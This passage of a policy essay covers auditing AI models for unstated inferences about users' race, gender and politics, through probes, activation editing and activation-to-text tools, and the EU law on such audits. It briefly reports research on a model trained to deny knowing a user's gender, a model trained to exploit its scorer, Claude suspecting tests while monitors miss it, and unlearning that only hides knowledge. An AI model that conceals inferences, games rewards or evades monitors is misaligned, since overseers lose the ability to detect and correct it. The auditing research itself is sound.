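A high response rate is weak evidence that a model infers anything about its users in ordinary conversations, because the researchers had asked it to guess. Most models also defaulted to describing the author as white, urban, affluent and well educated, and usually as male. If a model answers "white" whoever is writing, its answer contains no information about the user. Such a default can still cause harm, for instance if a medical chatbot assumes every patient is a man.

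A low response rate is not conclusive either. GPT-5 declined to guess in this test, but in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment its career recommendations varied with the user's sport. Developers can train a model not to name a user's gender without removing the representation of gender from its activations.

Testing a system's answers cannot reveal a representation that never affects them. Suppose an embedding encodes a user's sexual orientation but nothing downstream responds to that part of it. The system would give the same answers if the information were missing, so a black-box auditor could not tell the two cases apart. This gap matters in the EU because the CJEU has not so far held that Article 9 applies only when sensitive data is used.

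### Reading the source code

X has published much of the code behind its recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each component back to the programs and data that feed it. They excluded old code that the current system no longer uses.

X's language model, Grok, can attach 13 annotations to each post, including one for political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the released code, this label is "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the code uses it to filter or rank posts. However, the code can count how many left, right and neutral posts the system serves for each request and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. Both the annotations and the logging are off by default.

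Grok writes the label down, so it is not an unstated inference, and it describes a post rather than a reader. But the logged counts could reveal a good deal about a reader's politics. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had switched the logging on, which other programs read the logs, or how Grok decides that a post is left-wing. The release lacks the live settings, the prompts and the model. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

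Code audits work best for finding what engineers have named. An auditor who searches for "political" will find Grok's label, but not the unnamed political direction that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in their reconstruction of X's embedding. The release includes a program that sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, but no description of what each community represents. Some might correspond closely to a party or a religion, but an auditor would need X's data to find out.

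### Editing the activations

With access to activations, an auditor can investigate why a cue changes an answer. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Comparing answers to paired prompts can't by itself show that race was the reason, because colleges also differ in prestige and in the subjects they are known for.

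The researchers therefore edited the models' activations. They first ran open models on invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, such as credit decisions, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction, which they rescaled to a length of 1. While a model assessed the résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If *v* is the activation, *u* the direction and *b* the midpoint, the new activation is:

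v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose a toy model has two activations, (2, 1), and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If women score 2 on average and men −1, the midpoint is 0.5. The edit moves the score to that midpoint by subtracting 1.5 times the direction, which leaves (1.1, −0.2). Removing the direction entirely, as in the experiment on X's reconstructed embedding, would set everyone's score to 0, which is closer to the average man than to the average woman. In early trials, removing the directions also stopped some models from producing valid answers.

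After the edit, the gaps in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, including the one with colleges. The race direction came from a different set of texts that had nothing to do with alumni networks, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it, rather than responding only to prestige. The models otherwise worked much as before, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

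The experiment covered only two races and two genders, and treated each trait as a single direction in the model's activations. An auditor also needs to be able to change those activations. The researchers could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from outside, but they could edit activations only in the open models.

### A model trained to deny the user's gender

Auditors rarely know in advance what a model has inferred, which makes their methods hard to compare. Cywiński and colleagues solved this by training a known inference into two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, one that treated every user as female and one that treated every user as male. The training text contained 500 questions whose answers depend on gender, such as questions about health guidelines, along with examples in which the model denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers mixed in at least ten times as much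 unrelated conversation, because narrow training can leave unnaturally obvious traces in the activations.

A smaller model then acted as the auditor and guessed the gender, with or without help from various techniques. When the questions asked for the gender directly, the best technique needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it finish the sentence. This revealed the gender more than 90% of the time, as did letting the model write the user's next message.

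White-box tools also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. Some of their readings pointed to both genders. The model could also refuse a direct question without using the user's gender, so during many refusals the activations contained nothing about gender to find. Auditors should therefore examine activations while the model responds to a prompt where gender is relevant, such as a request for career advice, rather than while it refuses a direct question about the user's gender.

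This does not show that black-box methods are enough. The successful techniques needed more control than Anna has, because an ordinary chat window does not let users write the start of the chatbot's reply. The gender was also fixed in the weights and was the same for every user. If an auditor began a reply to Anna with "The user's gender is", those words could themselves prompt the chatbot to guess, as they could in the early probe experiments.

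### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only the traits its builder thought to look for. Anthropic has developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, without a list of traits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One learned to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learned to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more the text must have captured. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, and their descriptions could include a user's gender or occupation.

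The researchers used the tool to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The tool's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Claude apparently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found a likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages.

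A black-box auditor would have noticed the Russian reply and might well have attributed it to the mention of vodka. The tool showed that the model represented the user as Russian before vodka was mentioned, and nobody had asked the tool about the user's language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to such unprompted findings, because a tool asked "Does the model represent this user as Russian?" may return a plausible guess.

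The descriptions also contain false statements. They are more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The translator is itself a language model, so it may also add demographic inferences of its own. If the chatbot's activations represent only ballet, the translator might add that Anna is probably a woman, even though the chatbot had not inferred this.

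The method also takes a lot of compute, because the tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Covering every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reported that translating activations into text is proving feasible and that the company already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Lindsey also expects black-box monitoring to become less effective, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The monitors look for dangerous conduct by the model, but an auditor looking for guesses about users' demographics faces the same problem, because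 a model can make those guesses without writing them out.

### How much trust do these tools deserve?

Optimists can point to simple methods that work outside the data used to develop them. The directions in the hiring experiment came from invented scenarios, yet editing activations along them reduced bias on real résumés. This should have failed if demographic traits were scattered unpredictably through the model.

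The tools are also becoming easier to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a calculation that lists the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers, and have released the code and a public demonstration on an open model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons as detectors, without labelled examples. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but better than a keyword search. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, but calls this a working hypothesis.

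Sceptics reply that a tool's output can be easy to read and still be wrong. Garg's text baselines showed that a probe can score well by picking up obvious words in the conversation. A model may also encode one trait in several directions. Removing politics from X's reconstructed embedding took repeated projections, and Holmov and colleagues' probes carried over poorly from explicit statements to real chats. Linear probes and lenses can also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly.

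Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular practical problems. This is a limited setback for auditors, because they can show that a hiring model uses race without understanding the whole model. They only need to find one direction in its activations that represents race and show that it affects the model's decisions.

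The optimists' evidence is strongest when researchers find a named trait in an open model and can remove its effect by editing the activations. The sceptics' objections are most serious when researchers claim that a model does not represent a trait at all.

### When an audit finds nothing

A tool can miss an inference even when the model states it in writing. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their translator to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript, and it detected this suspicion less often than Claude stated it. The translator found no sign of the suspicion even in the tokens next to the written statement.

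The choice of layer also affects what an auditor finds. In another experiment, the researchers examined a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A translator trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring system. Descriptions from translators trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the scoring system. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer would have missed the cause of those habits.

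Auditors also need to check an operator's claim to have removed a trait. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. Similarly, if an operator trains a model until a particular probe no longer detects race or gender, the training could hide the trait rather than remove it.

Sample size also limits what an auditor can rule out. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no representation of race in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a service with a million conversations a day, that is 10,000 a day. This calculation assumes that the tool never misses a case. If it detects only half of the cases that an auditor plants as a test, the upper bound rises to about 2%.

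A negative result is most informative when the auditor has shown that the same method finds traits known to be present. Cywiński and colleagues have published their gender models, so auditors can test their methods on them. An operator could also plant an inference in a copy of its own model, ideally one that depends on what users write, and see whether the auditor finds it.

### What a regulator could ask for

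The proof a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to establish. To show that a system treats men and women differently, paired prompts are sufficient if they are realistic and run enough times. Demanding the model's activations would only give the operator a reason to delay.

Before concluding that a model represents a user's race, the regulator should expect a probe to outperform a text baseline on a kind of text the probe was not trained on. The auditor should also check that the probe responds to the user's race and not to that of someone else in the conversation. Choosing the layers and thresholds before seeing the results would prevent the auditor from trying hundreds of combinations and reporting only the one that worked. A description from a translation tool can suggest where to look but is too unreliable to prove a breach without support from another method.

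If the law depends on whether the model uses the inference, as Colorado's consent rule does, the auditor also needs to edit or steer the activations while the model performs its ordinary task. This should change the answers clearly more than pushing the activations equally far in a random direction does, and the model should otherwise keep working normally. The hiring experiment comes close to this standard because it combined paired résumés with an edit that removed most of the difference. Requiring a complete account of how the model reached each decision would be unreasonable, because nobody can yet provide one for a large model.

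An operator that says its model does not infer race should have to state which prompts, layers and tokens it tested, how small an effect it could have detected, and how often its method found planted examples. A regulator should not accept a claim that the operator found nothing without these details. It also should not require proof that race is completely absent from the model's activations, because no available method can provide it.

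Outsiders and operators could share the work. A researcher with a public account can show that a cue changes the answers, and the regulator can then ask the operator, which has the weights, to find out why. Researchers wouldn't need to prove what happens inside a model they can't inspect, and this could be done without making operators investigate every suspicion.

Results about a system as a whole may justify an order to change it, but they don't establish what happened to Anna. Her expert would have to rerun her own conversation to find that out. Even if the activations could not be interpreted, several hundred runs with "ballet" and several hundred with "boxing" would show whether mentioning ballet made the model more likely to suggest nursing.

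## May auditors lawfully look for them?

To find out whether a chatbot represents its users' race, an auditor usually needs people whose race is already known, both to train a probe and to check its predictions. Running the probe on real customers then labels each of them with a probable race. The audit may therefore turn activations that nobody had read into a spreadsheet of account numbers and probable races, which an employee could look up or a hacker could steal.

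*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) uses an example based on a Dutch case to explain why such labels are hard to avoid. A government agency looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' house. To find out whether these criteria, separately or together, act as a proxy for ethnicity, the agency has to compare them with the students' actual ethnicity. In the real case, the auditors lacked those data and had to test for bias against other groups.

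Even a simple measurement can create sensitive records. If X checked whether its feed was balanced by turning on the political post counts that Bekavac and Mayer found in its code, it would also create records of its readers' politics.

### Who is responsible for the new record?

Anna's operator is the controller of the new labels if it tests its own model. An audit firm that follows the operator's instructions is normally a processor. A university that chooses its own research question and a regulator that collects data for an investigation are both controllers.

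For gender, a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR is enough, and the operator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking whether its career advice treats women fairly. For race, the operator also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Van Bekkum considers explicit consent the only exception in the GDPR itself that sometimes suits bias testing. Other exceptions, including the one for scientific research, depend on further EU or national legislation, so a university's legal position may vary by country.

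### The exception for detecting bias

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provided some of that legislation. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10(2) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias. Article 10(5) allowed them to use sensitive data for this where strictly necessary.

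Article 10(5) was of little use for finding unstated inferences. It did not cover ordinary chatbots, or deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Van Bekkum read it as covering bias in the data sets but not bias encoded in the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told the Dutch dating app Breeze to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but Breeze could not rely on Article 10(5) because a dating app is not a high-risk system.

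In July 2026 the EU replaced Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The change was made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. This law is separate from the similarly named GDPR reform, which is still under negotiation. Companies could use Article 4a immediately because it belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applied. The duty to examine data sets starts later, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

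Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It therefore covers both Anna's operator and X. Under Article 4a(2), the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Anyone who relies on either paragraph must meet six conditions:

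1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the sensitive data and keep them secure, including by pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
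6. The company's records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and could not have used other data.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary" as a whole. Van Bekkum concludes from the CJEU's case law that this requires a precisely defined purpose and the least intrusive method that works. An operator that labelled all its customers by race would fail this test if a sample of a few thousand gave the same answer. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the EU's data protection authorities had also asked that sensitive data be used only where the risk from bias was sufficiently serious, as Mondaq reported. The final text does not use those words.

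### What the exception leaves out

Article 4a(2) suits activations better than the old rule did, because it mentions AI models and is not limited to data sets. But Article 4a(1) still refers to the duty in Article 10(2). On van Bekkum's reading of that reference, a company that sells hiring software could use sensitive data to examine its training data but not its model's activations. An employer using the software could examine both, but rarely has access to the activations. A court might avoid this odd result, because the legislators meant to extend the exception.

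The operator also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum thought the best basis for the old exception was the legal obligation to examine data sets. Anna's operator has no such obligation, because Article 4a(2) expressly creates none. It would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which gives users a right to object. If many users object, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

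The permission covers only detecting and correcting bias. The operator could not use it to run a race probe just because Anna had asked what the model inferred about her. It is less clear whether the permission covers testing X's recommender for political bias. EU equality directives do not cover political opinion, but X could argue that treating users differently because of their politics harms their fundamental rights.

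Outside auditors benefit least from Article 4a. A researcher who tests another company's chatbot is not its provider and, under the definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is not obviously a deployer either. The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which frees researchers from its duties but also means they can't rely on Article 4a.

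The AI Act's ban on access by "other parties" may cover a firm that the operator hires. The firm could argue that it is not another party because the GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, but the AI Act doesn't use that term. It would be safer for the firm to design the test and the operator's staff to run it, sharing only the overall results with the firm. The firm would then have to trust the operator to run the test honestly.

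### Testing without sensitive labels

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by inventing the users, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did to train their probes. But invented messages may not resemble real ones, so a probe trained on them may work poorly on real chats. Developers can generate more realistic synthetic data, but van Bekkum notes that they need a sample of real sensitive data to make it representative.

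Volunteers can give explicit consent and state their own race, which is more reliable than guessing it from surnames, since the CJEU has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. But volunteers may differ from other users, as they probably did in the study of X's recommender. Job applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer's request for consent. And volunteers can't consent on behalf of the people they write about. If Anna donated her chats, the auditor would also receive her question about her colleague Tomás Ferreira.

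For political opinions, auditors can use politicians as reference points. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their audit of X relied on political positions inferred for a large number of users, an approach that a platform could hardly copy without breaching the GDPR. They propose training the recommender so that it cannot predict the leanings of public political figures or parties. Politicians have usually made their politics public themselves, so one of Article 9's exceptions would normally cover these data. But a recommender trained this way might still distinguish ordinary users by their politics, and checking for that would require data on those users' political opinions. Far fewer public figures could serve as reference points for health or sexual orientation.

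Once an operator has found a political direction, it can remove it from everyone's embeddings without listing their political scores. In the earlier toy example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the user at (2, 1) had a score of 2, which the projection subtracted. The operator can combine these steps into a single matrix with the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives:

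(0.64 × 2 − 0.48 × 1, −0.48 × 2 + 0.36 × 1) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result is the same as before, but the software never calculates the score of 2 separately. A strict court might still regard the multiplication as processing political data.

Auditors can also publish only results for groups. This protects people from readers of the audit but not from the auditor, who still needs individual labels to calculate the averages. Results for small groups can also reveal an individual's score. Suppose ten users have an average score of 0.50 on a race probe, and the average falls to 0.46 when Anna closes her account. Anyone who knows she left can calculate that her score was (10 × 0.50) − (9 × 0.46) = 0.86.

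### Who can compel access?

An operator can usually turn away a researcher, but several public bodies have a legal right to inspect its systems:

| Who | Power | Against whom | Does it reach activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | GDPR, Article 58(1) | Any controller or processor | Very probably |
| European Commission | AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, in substance |
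| European Commission | AI Act, Article 75a | Operators of certain chatbots and of AI in very large platforms | Probably |
| Platform regulators and vetted researchers | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Stored embeddings probably, other activations doubtful |

Under Article 58(1), a data protection authority can carry out audits and obtain all the personal data and other information it needs. Subject to procedural law, it can also access premises and data processing equipment, which includes the servers that compute activations. The authority would not first have to prove that activations are personal data, because the operator is certainly processing Anna's message. It is less clear that the authority could order the operator to build a probe rather than hand over information it already has. But with access to the equipment, the authority's own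 experts could run the test.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come closest to mentioning activations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, it can demand access to a model either to assess compliance, when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this can include the weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations are an obvious example of such a state, so this access would allow probing and steering. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can require the provider to switch off logging of their work.

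But the Commission can use Article 92 only for the AI Act's own purposes. Unstated guesses about race might count as a systemic risk if they arose from the capabilities of the most advanced models and harmed fundamental rights on a large scale. A guess that affected only Anna's career advice would not count as a systemic risk.

The new Article 75a concerns whole AI systems. It lets the Commission's AI Office order access to chatbots whose operators also developed the underlying model, and to AI systems in very large platforms such as X. The AI Office can also order an operator to keep data, which might preserve logged activations. But under the European Parliament and Council's text, information collected this way may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation", so the AI Office probably could not hand over Anna's activations as evidence in a GDPR case. A careers website that rents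 its model from another company would generally fall under national authorities rather than the AI Office.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more useful for recommender systems. Very large platforms must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and since 29 October 2025 vetted researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data, as the Bulgarian regulator CRC explains. According to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), requests can concern how recommendations and algorithms work. Researchers could therefore plausibly ask for X's stored embeddings, which they previously had to reconstruct from outside. But a right to data does not clearly include a right to run X's models and record new activations.

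*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that researchers who ask for personal data must also show that they comply with the GDPR. They would still need a lawful source of political labels to test X's embeddings for politics. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* raises the concern that universities anywhere in the world can apply and the data may end up in countries with weaker protection.

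### Can an operator refuse to look?

No EU law expressly requires a chatbot operator to probe its model's activations for race or politics. An operator might decide that it is safer not to test, because finding race could be evidence of a breach of Article 9. Article 4a permits the test, but it does not permit the operator to go on using race in its service.

Not knowing about these inferences protects an operator less than it might seem. The CJEU has ruled that data can be sensitive regardless of what the operator intends. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and those that must carry out an impact assessment have to consider risks in advance.

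Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's argument that companies can no longer claim ignorance is strong when an operator has the model's weights and researchers have found the trait in similar systems. The operator can test the model with invented messages without labelling any customers, so it can't cite Article 9 as a reason not to test. If it needs data from real users to check for bias, Article 4a may allow that. The argument is weaker for a careers website that rents its model and receives only text. The website can compare the answers to paired prompts and ask the AI company for test results, but it can't run a probe itself.

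A duty to look would not justify probing every customer. The operator should start with invented messages or volunteers, and examine a sample of real users only if serious doubts remain. These tests might still miss something, but an operator that chose not to run them will find it harder to show that it took care. That matters because data protection authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.
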